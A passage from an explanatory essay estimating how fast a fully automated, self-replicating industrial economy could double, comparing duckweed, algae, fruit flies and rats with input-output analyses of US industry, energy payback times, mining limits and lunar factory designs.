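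The commenter's energy figures are less accurate. Mehta and Kondev's yield for bacteria implies about 10 MJ per kilogram of dry cell, or perhaps 3 MJ per kilogram including the cell's water, so 1 MJ is too low. The industrial figure looks too high for heavy equipment. Binder lists 13 MJ per kilogram for steel, 28 for common plastics, 37 for copper and 76 for aluminium. In one of Binder's worked examples, an aluminium smelting cell of about 200 tonnes is built mostly from concrete, carbon and steel, and its materials average only 13 MJ per kilogram. Figures near 100 are realistic for specialised parts, such as the nickel mesh in a battery, at 135.

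The thermodynamic minimum is about 7 MJ per kilogram for steel and about 29 for aluminium, and Binder finds that most materials fall between a few MJ and a few tens. These values are well below the 100 MJ, which the commenter also attributed to the strength of chemical bonds and which would be hard to reduce if that were the cause. Scarce metals better illustrate the problem with rock, because crushing their ore takes far more energy than the chemistry.

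A kilogram of dry duckweed, at 18 MJ, therefore holds more energy than it takes to make a kilogram of steel, so duckweed cannot double in days mainly because its material takes little energy to make. The larger difference is in power per kilogram. In the round-number illustration, 50 grams of mat store energy at 8 watts, or 160 watts per kilogram. The commenter estimated 1 to 10 watts per kilogram for industrial equipment, based partly on designs for self-copying factories on the Moon and on asteroids.

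With those values and 100 MJ per kilogram, industry would take between about four months and three years to make its own mass. The commenter's summary, "several months to a year", fits only the more powerful equipment in that range. With an average of 30 MJ per kilogram, industry would take between five weeks and a year. Duckweed takes 1.3 days, mainly because it puts at least 16 times as much power into each kilogram.

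### Where engineers already do better than evolution

Solar cells convert sunlight far more efficiently than plants do. Binder expects that panels made from two stacked layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, could reach 25 per cent efficiency. The laboratory record for such cells is 28 per cent, and the theoretical ceiling for two layers is about 46 per cent. Under average sunlight of 200 watts per square metre, a 25 per cent panel would deliver about 40 watts per square metre after losses to dust, heat and wiring. *P. celeri* stored an average of about 6.5 watts per square metre over four months outdoors.

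This sixfold advantage overstates the gain for a self-copying system. The alga's 6.5 watts are what remains after it has built new cells, whereas the panel's electricity still has to run the mines, smelters and factories that make another panel, and some of it is lost as heat along the way. Even so, the comparison shows that photosynthesis is not the best possible way to collect sunlight.

Solar panels now on sale are more efficient than duckweed but take much longer to generate the energy used to make them. Binder puts this time at about a year. A panel that delivers 30 to 40 watts per square metre and takes a year to do this must have needed about 1,000 MJ per square metre to make, roughly a thousand times the energy in a square metre of duckweed. Much of that energy goes into glass, metal and other material that lets a panel last 25 years outdoors, while a frond lasts about a month. A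 device that took duckweed's 0.9 MJ per square metre to make and delivered a solar cell's 40 watts would generate that energy in about six hours. Nobody has made one, though Binder's design for a thin plastic panel that lasts only a year is somewhat closer to it.

Evolution also appears to have left photosynthetic microbes growing more slowly than they could. PCC 7942, a close relative of UTEX 2973, has a best doubling time of 4.9 hours. The two genomes differ by 55 single letters, one inserted or deleted stretch and one reversed stretch. Ungerer and colleagues traced much of the difference in photosynthesis to the chain of molecules that carries electrons away from photosystem II, the protein complex that splits water. Both strains have about the same amount of photosystem II, and it can work equally fast in both. The slower strain has too few carriers further along the chain, so the electrons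 back up. The faster strain has 2.4 times as much of one carrier and 1.6 times as much photosystem I, which pulls electrons through the chain. Its maximum rate of photosynthesis is about twice as high.

A modest change in the proportions of existing parts was thus enough to make a large difference. The slower strain may not be badly adapted, though. At a light level of 400 units, close to the day-and-night average outdoors, the two strains grow at similar rates, and the fast one grows faster only in stronger light. The fast strain's ancestor lost its speed while it was kept in a culture collection, and researchers recovered a fast-growing strain by picking a single colony from a mixed culture. Cells can evidently lose the ability to double rapidly in bright light and rich carbon dioxide when it gives them no advantage.

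Genetic engineers have also found that *P. celeri* stays highly productive after they delete the genes for making lutein, one of its pigments, even though the altered cells contain less pigment for photosynthesis.

### What a floating plant does not have to build

Binder accepts that algae prove self-replication can be much faster than any industry has achieved, but concludes that nothing like them could power a real economy, because they cannot generate electricity, move energy over long distances, hold a large, stable shape or work metal. The forum commenter argued that cells cannot work metal because all their parts have to survive in the same conditions. Proteins and DNA fall apart in heat, so no cell can contain a steel furnace. An industry can keep its furnace and its delicate electronics in separate buildings.

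These missing abilities are part of the reason duckweed grows fast. Water holds the plant up, so it needs no trunk, and each frond uses its energy where it collects it, so the plant needs no power lines. Suppose every square metre of mat also had to grow a kilogram of wood to hold it in the air. Equally efficient leaves would then have to supply the energy for 21 times as much mass. At the same 18 MJ per kilogram, the energy needed would rise from 0.9 MJ to 18.9 MJ, and the time to gather it from 1.3 days to about 27.

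An economy is more like a woody plant than like duckweed. Its solar panels have to supply the energy to build both more panels and the cables, smelters, lorries, machine tools and chip factories, none of which collect sunlight. Duckweed can double in a day or two because almost all of its mass is collector. How much slower an industry must grow depends on how many kilograms of other equipment each square metre of panel has to support, and how much energy each kilogram takes to make.

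## Fruit flies and rats: the animals used as the yardstick

Davidson and Hadshar based their estimate on fruit flies and rats because these animals have brains, and a machine that could rebuild an economy would also have to sense its surroundings and decide what to build next. Animals also have to grow eyes, muscles and nerves before they can breed, so their doubling times might show how much complexity slows a replicator down.

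### Where the two figures come from

The fly figure comes from a calculation in a footnote to the Forethought note. At 29 °C a fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day from her first day as an adult. Davidson and Hadshar reasoned that one pair would become 202 adults in eight days, a doubling time of about a day. The total seems to include two days' worth of eggs. One day's worth would give 102 adults and a doubling time of 1.4 days, so the difference hardly matters. They called the calculation naive, since it assumes that every egg survives and every female lays as fast as she can.

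Measured fruit fly populations still double in days, but they take several times longer than the footnote's figure. Biologists measure growth with a life table, which records how many animals survive to each age and how many young they have at that age. One life table for the common laboratory fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, gives 38 offspring per fly, a generation time of 21 days and a growth rate of 0.17 per day, so the population would double in about four days. For a related pest, *Drosophila suzukii*, the same work gives 28 offspring per fly, a generation time of 28 days and a doubling time of just under six days.

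The rat figure is harder to check. Davidson and Hadshar took it from a chapter of an Indian school textbook, available online as SATHEE's *Organisms and populations*. The chapter gives the Norway rat a growth rate of 0.015, without a unit, a source or the conditions in which the rats lived. The doubling time is 46 days if the rate is per day, and 46 years, which is absurd for rats, if it is per year. But the chapter's next sentence gives a rate of 0.0205 for India's human population in 1981, which can only be per year, so the reader has to guess the unit each time.

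The six-week figure may go back to the ecologist P. H. Leslie, who applied actuarial methods to voles and rats. His *On the Use of Matrices in Certain Population Mathematics* (1945) works through an example with an "imaginary" population of Norway rats, divided into 21 age groups of a month each. If this is the origin, the six-week doubling time was calculated rather than observed in a real colony.

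### From offspring to doubling time

Suppose each female leaves R₀ daughters that survive to breed, and G is the generation time. The population then multiplies by R₀ in each generation. A population growing at rate r multiplies by e^(rG) in the same time, so the two must be equal, which gives

r = ln(R₀) / G

If each female leaves 100 surviving daughters and a generation lasts 14 days, r is ln(100)/14, or 0.33 per day. The population then doubles every 2.1 days, or between six and seven times per generation.

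The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the number of surviving daughters, so it is more sensitive to generation time than to that number. If each female had 200 surviving daughters instead of 100, the doubling time would fall only to 1.8 days. With 100 daughters but a seven-day generation, it would fall to about one day. Savage, Gillooly and colleagues (2004) make the same point about real species in *Effects of Body Size and Temperature on Population Growth*. Between 3 and 30 surviving offspring, the logarithm rises only from about 1 to 3, so most of the variation in growth rates comes from generation time.

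The formula also shows that the textbook's rat figure is plausible. If a rat generation took 150 days (a round number for illustration), a growth rate of 0.015 per day would require about ten surviving daughters per female, which a few litters could produce.

The simple formula treats a mother's offspring as if they all arrived at the same time. Birch (1948), in *The Intrinsic Rate of Natural Increase of an Insect Population*, showed how much difference this makes for the rice weevil, a beetle that lives in stored grain. He used an equation that counts each daughter according to when she arrives:

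1 = Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x)

Here l(x) is the chance that a newborn female survives to age x, m(x) is the number of daughters she has at that age, and the growth rate is the value of r that makes the sum equal 1. At 29 °C, in wheat with 14 per cent moisture, the simple formula gave a growth rate of 0.57 per week, which means a doubling time of 8.5 days. The full equation gave 0.76 per week, or 6.4 days.

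The difference comes from eggs laid early. Females lay for about ten weeks, but the first two weeks of laying account for 85 per cent of the growth rate and the first three for 94 per cent. An egg laid a week later adds less than half as much to growth, because the population more than doubles in that week. Birch had to borrow his figures for adult survival from another beetle species, but when he left out adult deaths, the rate rose only to 0.77.

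| Animal | Offspring per parent | Generation time | Growth rate per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked illustration | 100 daughters | 14 days | 0.33 | 2.1 days |
| *D. melanogaster* | 38 | 21 days | 0.17 | 4.1 days |
| *D. suzukii* | 28 | 28 days | 0.12 | 5.8 days |
| Rice weevil, 29 °C | about 113 daughters | 8.3 weeks | 0.11 | 6.4 days |
| Norway rat, textbook value | not given | not given | 0.015 | 46 days |

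Machines that take a long time to build could also have a short doubling time, provided each makes many copies. Making factories last longer would raise their growth rate only slightly, because the copies a factory made in its tenth year would add little to an already enormous stock.

A fly can leave 100 daughters because an egg weighs far less than an adult, and the larva then eats and grows by itself. To match the fly, a factory that delivered finished copies would have to process 100 times its own mass and have the energy to do so. Engineers could use the fly's method only if a small seed factory could finish building itself from local materials.

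### The quarter-power rule

In the comments on the forum version of the Forethought note, Davidson questioned a proposal for swarms of engineered "flies" that would merge into large robots. He wrote that bigger and more sophisticated organisms take longer to reproduce, and that it wasn't clear engineers could get around this.

A species' maximum population growth rate falls roughly as its body mass to the power of one quarter, so an animal 10,000 times heavier than another multiplies about a tenth as fast. Savage and colleagues credit Fenchel and several later authors with establishing the pattern in the 1970s and 1980s. In the early data, single-celled organisms, cold-blooded animals and warm-blooded animals fell on three separate lines, all with an exponent of about −0.275. Hennemann (1983), in *Relationship among body mass, metabolic rate and the intrinsic rate*, calculated growth rates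 for 44 mammal species and found an exponent of −0.26.

Savage and colleagues analysed the effects of size and temperature together in 30 species, from algae to rodents, spanning 12 orders of magnitude in mass. They found an exponent of −0.22. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, −0.20 to −0.23, excludes the −0.25 their theory predicts, and they suggested that small differences between groups might be responsible. They left out one set of insect data in which heavier species grew faster, because it disagreed with every other source and they believed it was wrong. Growth rates rose with temperature about as fast as the rates of chemical reactions in cells do, slightly more than doubling for each 10 °C.

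Flies and rats fit the rule fairly well. A 300-gram rat weighs about 300,000 times as much as a 1-milligram fly, so its doubling time should be about 23 times as long. Starting from the measured four days for *D. melanogaster*, that gives 96 days. If the fly was at 25 °C, correcting for the rat's body temperature of 37 °C shortens this to about 37 days, compared with the textbook's 46. (The two masses and the fly's temperature are round assumptions.)

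Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted replication time against mass for 126 species, along with nine real or proposed machines. Their trend line gives

t = 1.78 × 10⁷ M^(1/4)

with t in seconds and M in kilograms. Their "replication time" is closer to the time an organism takes to mature than to a doubling time. The line gives about 53 minutes for a bacterium of 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, six and a half days for a 1-milligram fly and five months for a 300-gram rat.

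Individual species can lie far from the line. Heip, Smol and Absillis, in *Influence of Temperature on the Reproductive Potential of Oncholaimus oxyuris*, studied a large predatory roundworm in a brackish Belgian pond. Its generation time was 101 days even at 25 °C, and their formula gives a doubling time of about 24 days at that temperature, much longer than its size would suggest. The rule predicts a thousandfold change in growth rate over 12 orders of magnitude of mass, so the overall pattern can hold even if a species grows several times faster or slower than expected. The line may also be closer to the fastest breeders of each size than to typical species, because laboratory biologists tend to choose animals that breed readily.

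### Would the same causes slow a machine?

Biologists disagree about why the rule holds. Savage and colleagues favour an explanation based on blood vessels and similar supply networks, which branch repeatedly to reach every part of a body. In their theory, this geometry makes the body's total energy use rise only as mass to the power of three quarters, so power per kilogram falls as mass to the power of one quarter. If each kilogram of new animal takes about the same energy to make, as they assume, the time needed to make it rises by the same factor. This is the calculation T = e/p, with p falling as the body gets larger.

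Industry also has supply networks, such as roads, pipes and power lines, but it doesn't have to supply everything from one center, as an animal's heart does. Builders can put a second factory beside a second mine and a second field of solar panels, and the new site doesn't have to slow the old one. Long-distance supply would limit growth only where factories depended on a few central sites.

Heat loss is an older explanation. Large animals have less skin per kilogram than small ones, so they lose heat more slowly. As SATHEE explains, small warm-blooded animals such as shrews and hummingbirds lose heat quickly and have to use a lot of energy to replace it. But simple geometry predicts an exponent of one third rather than one quarter, and the need to keep warm cannot explain why algae and insects also follow the rule.

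Machines, like insects, have to get rid of heat. During the Second World War, Birch found that insects in large piles of wheat could thrive only near the surface, because deeper down their own heat made survival impossible. A dense block of working machines would have a similar problem, but engineers can add fans, water cooling and radiators, although these add to the mass that has to be built. Machines can also tolerate a much wider range of temperatures than insects can. The rice weevil's growth rate fell from 0.76 per week at 29 °C to 0.12 at 33.5 °C, a doubling time of about 40 days, which is almost as slow as a rat's.

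Upkeep may also contribute, since larger animals spend more of their energy on staying alive relative to growth and reproduction. A rat has to eat every day whether or not it breeds, while a lathe that is switched off needs almost nothing. Machines wear out and need repairs, but if they last for years and the stock doubles in weeks, replacing worn-out machines takes only a small share of output.

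Slow development is probably the easiest cause of slow doubling for machines to avoid. Savage and colleagues report that the time before an animal first breeds rises roughly as the quarter power of its mass. A young rat has to keep its heart, gut and brain working while they grow. A robot can start work at full size, because factories can make its arms, motors and computer at the same time and then join them, though the factories also take time to build.

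Size could also slow machines, for reasons specific to machines. Freitas and Merkle note that the output of engines and electric motors scales with a one-third power, as simple geometry suggests. They expected the replication time of a given machine design to rise with its length, because a mechanical arm can move equally fast at any size but a larger one has further to go. Fish show a comparable difference between enlarging a design and changing it, though evolution changes designs much more slowly than engineers can. Among closely related fish populations, growth slows with an exponent near one third, and the exponent approaches one quarter only among species that have had longer to diverge.

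It is also unclear which mass to use in the formula for an industry. If the replicator is everything people have built, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, the trend line gives a replication time of more than 3,000 years, yet people built most of that mass in about the last century. If the replicator is a single 100-kilogram robot, the trend line gives less than two years, but such a robot cannot copy itself. The relevant mass is that of the smallest set of factories with full closure, and nobody knows how large that is.

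Freitas and Merkle treated organisms as a benchmark for the minimum performance to expect from future replicating machines, which is nearly the opposite of what Davidson and Hadshar concluded from biology. Freitas and Merkle also wrote that the scaling laws for mechanical replicators still needed study.

### Whether a brain makes the comparison fair

Having a brain does not seem to slow reproduction much. After correcting for body size and temperature, Savage and colleagues found that population growth rates overlapped almost completely between groups, from single cells to mammals. The separate lines in the earlier data suggest that becoming an animal may slow reproduction somewhat, but they do not show that brains are the reason. The fly's doubling time seems to depend more on its small size and warm body than on its brain.

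The fruit fly is an arbitrary cutoff. By the quarter-power rule, an animal with a sixteenth of a fly's mass should double in half the time. If any brain is enough, the estimate should use the smallest animal that has one. Requiring a brain that could run an economy would rule out even the rat.

A self-replicating robot may not need a brain. Machine tools follow detailed instructions without one, and Freitas and Merkle list moving control out of the replicator among the factors that affect its speed. AI systems in a data centre could direct simple machines, although an economy that grew this way would also have to make more computers. Flies cannot take such instructions even though they have brains, as Davidson and Hadshar admitted in their footnote. In the forum discussion, Davidson also doubted that designers could write all the flexible behaviour of human workers into a fly's DNA.

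Like bacteria in broth, flies and rats start with ready-made food. A rice weevil population doubles in under a week, but it feeds on wheat that took months to grow.

Flies and rats are also a poor guide to how fast an animal could possibly multiply. The textbook behind the rat figure says that populations evolve towards a high growth rate in the habitat where they live, which is rarely empty. In one experiment, fruit flies that had evolved in crowded conditions multiplied faster in crowds than flies from uncrowded populations did. Most organisms can grow much faster than they usually do in nature, which suggests that fast growth has disadvantages. The roundworm that Heip and colleagues studied is the dominant predator in its pond even though it breeds so slowly.

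Flies and rats also carry all their production machinery in their bodies, so each new fly has to grow its own gut, muscles, nerves and reproductive organs. An industry can divide the work among specialised plants, so that one chip plant serves millions of robots and no robot has to contain one. This avoids a great deal of duplication, but it makes the plants depend on one another. No single plant could start a new industry the way a pair of flies with enough food can start a new population anywhere.

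## Today's industry with free labour

Unlike any animal, industry can already make every machine in a modern economy from ore, oil and sand, but people still do much of the work. If machines did all of it and their owners reinvested all the output, today's kinds of mines, factories and power stations could probably double in about a year. With current solar panels instead of fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to a year and a half.

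### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar's guess of about a year for robots built with today's physical technology rests on two calculations in an appendix to the Forethought note. One divides the value of US manufacturing's physical capital by its annual value added (its sales minus the materials and services it bought). Davidson and Hadshar gave the 2022 figures as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but they evidently meant trillions, since Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026) counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings in the whole US economy. The ratio is about 2.1 either way, so American factories produce their own value in roughly two years.

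If new factories could start work immediately, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years. Davidson and Hadshar instead started from a doubling time of two years. They thought slow factory construction was a small problem, and expected round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of replacing human workers. They then lowered their estimate to a year or less because AI management might make factories two to four times as productive.

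The ratio is crude. A biscuit factory counts as much as a lathe factory, although only lathes help build more factories. Value added also includes machines that only replace worn-out ones. Building a new factory also takes metal, cement and energy from industries whose capital the $5.4 trillion excludes.

The other calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A US manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night does three times as much work, and AI that directs it as skilfully as the best workers might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

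Davidson and Hadshar considered this too fast, mainly because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. If robots have to double in a year, the manufacturer has to pay off the factory in a year too, so the annual charge is ten times as high. With a two-year doubling time the charge is five times as high, but a robot also does almost five times as much work in two years as in five months, which could roughly cover the increase. Builders would also charge far more to put up a factory in weeks than in the usual one or two years. These corrections lengthened the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then supposed that AI might remove the half of a robot's cost that pays for human thinking, which shortened the estimate to about a year or less.

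The agreement between the two results is weaker support than it appears, because both reach one year only after a rough allowance for the benefits of AI. Without that allowance, both would be between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the robot calculation, and their appendix concludes more loosely that early doublings would take on the order of a few years.

### How input-output tables give a growth rate

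Binder replaced the single ratio with accounts for about 400 industries. An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest detailed US tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

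The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. A made-up economy with only two industries, steelworks and machine factories, shows how the calculation works:

- A machine factory needs $1 of machines to make $1 of new machines a year, and uses up $0.40 of steel in the process.
- A steelworks needs $3 of machines to make $1 of steel a year.

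Suppose the economy starts with $220 of machines, $100 in machine factories and $120 in steelworks. The steelworks make $40 of steel a year, exactly enough for the factories to make $100 of new machines. If the owners divide the new machines between the industries in the same proportions, both grow at 100/220, or 0.45 per year, and the economy doubles in about 18 months.

Any other division is slower at first. With $160 of machines in the factories and $60 in the steelworks, there would be enough steel for only $50 of new machines, and more than two-thirds of factory capacity would be idle.

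Wear and working hours also affect the doubling time. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, replacing them takes $22 of the $100, so growth falls to 0.35 per year and the economy takes almost two years to double. If both industries then run their machines for twice as many hours, and the machines still last as many years, output doubles to $200. After replacements, growth is 0.81 per year, and the economy doubles in about ten months.

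For the full economy, Binder solves the same problem with one equation:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists every industry's annual output, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of an industry's output, A contains the materials and services it uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment and buildings it needs. Total output therefore has to equal what the industries use up, replace and add. All the industries that the machines depend on can grow in step at only one rate, which is the fastest the economy can sustain.

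### About a year, with 2017 methods

Part 1 gives a growth rate of 0.61 per year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years, if labour were free and plants kept their present hours. Robots can work longer hours than people, so Binder expects an automated economy to operate somewhere between a wartime emergency schedule, with plants running around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops, and a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He then adds complications one at a time.

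| Complication added | Emergency working | All 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.85 per year (10 months) | 1.38 per year (6 months) |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| New equipment waits 1 month, buildings 6 months | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |

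Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers, and that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The server figure relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in his table in Part 1, when robot bodies are ten times as expensive and each worker's thinking takes ten times as much computing, growth under emergency working falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18.

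Robots affect the economy's doubling time less than their short payback time suggests. Binder's robot repays its cost in six weeks, rather than the five months Davidson and Hadshar first calculated, because it costs less than a third as much. But the economy he models takes most of a year to double. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. Construction makes up nearly 20 per cent and machinery 17 per cent, whereas machinery is only about 1 per cent of US output today. Even after solving robot assembly, industry would still have to build all the plants that supply it.

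The result does not seem to be specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data, and found similar rates after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures looked unreliable.

### Older and cheaper ways of making things

Companies chose their 2017 production methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* (2026), Binder asks how much faster the economy could grow if owners adapted these methods to free labour without inventing anything. They could stop building offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. They could bring average plants up to the standard of the best ones. They could build lighter equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine's thirtieth year of service adds almost nothing to an economy that has doubled 30 times by then. They could also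 use more robot workers and less specialised machinery.

Binder is most confident about removing what only human workers need. That change alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months, if builders work as fast as the best current examples and regulation causes no delay. All the changes together give 1.28 to 1.41 per year, a doubling time of about six months. Where the rate falls in that range depends on how flimsy engineers can make equipment before it fails, and Binder says he is unsure about this.

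Old statistics support the idea that industry could grow faster with different methods. Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate for several years going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, so each worker produced more but each dollar of output needed more equipment. With nearly free robot labour, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery would be a better choice than a modern one with five workers and a lot of machinery.

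He then let each industry choose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries made products similar enough to compare across the decades. Using only goods he could compare in physical units, and leaving out offices and the like, he got a rate of 1.12 per year. When he included goods he could compare only by inflation-adjusted value, along with better management and lighter equipment, the rate rose to between 1.69 and 1.84.

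Binder's central range for growth with existing methods is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Physical quantities reasonably support the lower rate, but the higher rate depends on comparing the prices of very different goods from different decades. He also did not recalculate the effects of running out of fossil fuels for these methods, although fuel matters a great deal.

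### Why energy sets the pace once the oil is gone

In Part 4, Binder reports a payback time for each industry. This is how long the industry must run to make as much of its own product as its expansion uses, directly and through its suppliers. In the made-up economy, a steelworks that makes $1 of steel a year needs $3 of machines, which contain $1.20 of steel, so its payback time is 1.2 years. The payback time for a machine factory is one year.

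The two-industry economy grows more slowly than either industry's payback time would allow, because machine factories have to equip the steelworks as well as themselves. The economy therefore needs 2.2 years to produce the value of its own machines. The same effect appears on a larger scale in Binder's results, which assume emergency working, paid-for robots and computers, and no capital that exists only for human workers.

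| Industry | Payback time with current energy | Payback time with electricity from today's solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Fastest growth of the whole economy** | **1.15 per year** | **0.48 per year** |

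With current energy sources, the economy could double in about seven months at the fastest. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time, but by itself it would allow a growth rate of 9 per year. Binder calls energy the most tightly bottlenecked sector, and it does rank first, but removing the bottleneck would help only moderately. If energy were free, the maximum growth rate would rise from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, and the doubling time would fall from seven months to five and a half. Steel, machine tools and other capital goods would then be the main limit.

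Electric power limits growth in the solar economy. Its payback time of 1.6 years would hold growth to 0.64 per year even if the other industries needed no equipment. Including their equipment lowers the rate to 0.48, a doubling time of about 17 months. A gas-fired power station needs little equipment for the energy it delivers, because most of that energy comes from the fuel. A solar farm uses no fuel, so nearly all the energy and material it needs goes into building it, before it delivers any power. The economy would also need about 1.4 times as much electricity, by the estimate in Part 1, to replace the fuel that factories and vehicles now burn.

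Part 1 gives similar rates using costs projected for 2030: 0.45 per year for solar panels with four hours of battery storage, 0.50 for nuclear power, and 0.79 for fossil fuels. Four hours of storage would not last a night, so a real solar economy might grow even more slowly, unless engineers redesigned its equipment for fast copying instead of long life.

### Scarce materials and rising prices

A commenter on the forum version of the Forethought note objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials to make more factories, and that the prices of these inputs would soar as soon as demand rose.

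Prices would probably rise. A higher price moves income from robot makers to mine owners, who could invest it in more mines, and encourages everyone to use less of the material, but it does not use up any copper. Growth would slow if each new tonne took more machinery and energy to extract, or if no more could be extracted. Binder can test the effect of harder extraction with input-output tables by raising the amount of capital that mines need and solving the equation again.

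If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital per tonne, growth under emergency working would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 per year. The actual increase would stay below tenfold for a long time. Mined copper ore contained about 2 per cent metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would need twice as much mining capital per tonne of copper, and one ten times the size about 3.3 times as much. Iron ore is so plentiful that even an economy ten times the present size would need no more than 40 per cent more mining capital per tonne.

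Copper could become much harder to obtain after that. Below a grade of about 0.1 per cent, the metal no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock, and extraction could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Builders could avoid much of the problem by switching to aluminium. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker than a copper one but weighs half as much.

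Oil is a more serious problem. A tenfold rise in the capital needed for oil and gas would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.41 per year, lengthening the doubling time from 11 months to 20. About 1,500 billion barrels recoverable with current technology remain, roughly half the original total. Binder estimates that building a second copy of today's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the fuel burned in the process. An economy five times the present size would take at least 2,500 billion, far more than current technology can recover. Oil shale, a rock that yields oil when heated, might add 1,000 to 1,500 billion barrels at very high cost, which would make a fivefold economy barely possible. Coal would last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An economy that doubled several times would therefore have to switch from fossil fuels to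 something like solar power, for which the table gives a slower growth rate.

### Mines that take years to open

The commenter also objected that new mines take a long time to open. Finding a deposit and showing that it is worth mining takes over a decade on average. Planning and permits take another 1.8 years, and construction and start-up take 2.6 years. Unlike a robot factory, which can go almost anywhere, a mine has to be built where the minerals are.

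Davidson replied that robots could double in less than three years even if mines take three years to build. If robots double every year, there are eight times as many after three years, so each round of building can open eight times as many mines as the last. The robots' owners would have to devote a larger share of their robot labour to mines. He thought this was feasible because mines cost much less than the rest of industry's physical capital.

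The reply is correct for an economy that is already growing steadily, and the cost can be calculated. Suppose new mines would take 1 per cent of output if they opened immediately. Mines that open in three years must supply an economy eight times as large, so they would take 8 per cent of today's output if builders paid for everything at the start. If builders spread the spending evenly over the three years, the share would be between 3 and 4 per cent.

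A formula in Part 3 covers the harsher case in which everything is slow to build, not only mines:

g = k e^(−gτ)

Here k is the growth rate without delays, and τ is the time before new capital starts to work. With k at 0.79 per year and a three-year delay for every building and machine, g is 0.31 per year and the doubling time is 2.2 years. The doubling time is shorter than the delay, just as *E. coli* can divide in less time than it takes to copy its DNA.

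The decade of exploration is harder to dismiss. An economy that doubled every year would be about 1,000 times as large after ten years, so work that is small relative to that later economy would be enormous compared with current output if it had to be done ten years ahead. Known deposits can postpone the problem. Copper reserves of 980 million tonnes exceed the roughly 800 million tonnes mined in all of history, so the world's copper stock could double once without new discoveries. A second doubling would take another 1,600 million tonnes, and the two together would exceed the 2,100 million tonnes in all identified deposits, including those not worth mining today. At one doubling a year, geologists would have to start finding copper much faster within about two years, or builders would have to be using aluminium by then.

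Davidson's argument also does not apply to the first three years, when the only mines to open would be those already under construction. Robot makers would have to get metal for the early robots from existing mines, partly by outbidding other buyers.

The commenter also asked who would finance the mines if AI drove interest rates very high. Davidson answered that his estimate based on the cost of a robot already allowed for expensive capital, and that owners could build mines with their own machines and make them less durable. Binder accounts for the same cost when analysing delays, by counting the growth an economy loses while its capital sits in an unfinished building.

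### What averages can hide

Binder's tables divide output into 398 industries, but the US government reports equipment and buildings for only about 70 broader groups. He gives each industry the average for its group, so a chip plant counts as needing the same capital per dollar of output as a factory that assembles electronic instruments. Chip plants are among the most expensive factories ever built, so the average probably understates the capital they need. Binder has said he doubts chips would hold back an economy designed for fast growth, since they are a small part of its total capital and builders could make up for long lead times by starting more plants. He also conceded that the data might hide such a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

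Materials that industry uses in tiny amounts pose a similar problem. The world produces only 7 to 8 tonnes of iridium a year, and one type of equipment for making hydrogen depends on it. Strong magnets that work at high temperatures need dysprosium, and miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its mass in other rare earths to get enough. These metals account for very little in a table of dollar values, but a shortage could still stop production of particular products until engineers found substitutes. Binder points to other designs for both products, though magnets without rare earths are much weaker.

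The tables also describe an economy that trades, but Binder treats the United States as closed. The calculation therefore assumes that American plants make the goods the country now imports, using American methods. This is a reasonable approximation for steel or cement. It is less reliable for specialised equipment that only one or two firms in the world can make, because no American figures exist for the cost of making it.

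Finally, the tables show how industries operate at their present size, whereas machinery would have to grow from 1 to 17 per cent of output. Larger production usually lowers costs, which Binder leaves out. But a sudden expansion also needs sites, suppliers and software, and nobody has data on these because no country has ever devoted a sixth of its output to making machinery.

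## The 1980 lunar factory and other designs for self-copying machines

Today's industry can make all its own parts, but only through hundreds of industries that supply one another. Engineers have tried to work out how much of this would fit into a single factory, or a colony of small machines, that builds copies of itself. Their designs would take from a few months to half a century to replicate. Nobody has built any of them, and the replication time of the best-known design was a starting assumption.

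### What a self-copying machine needs

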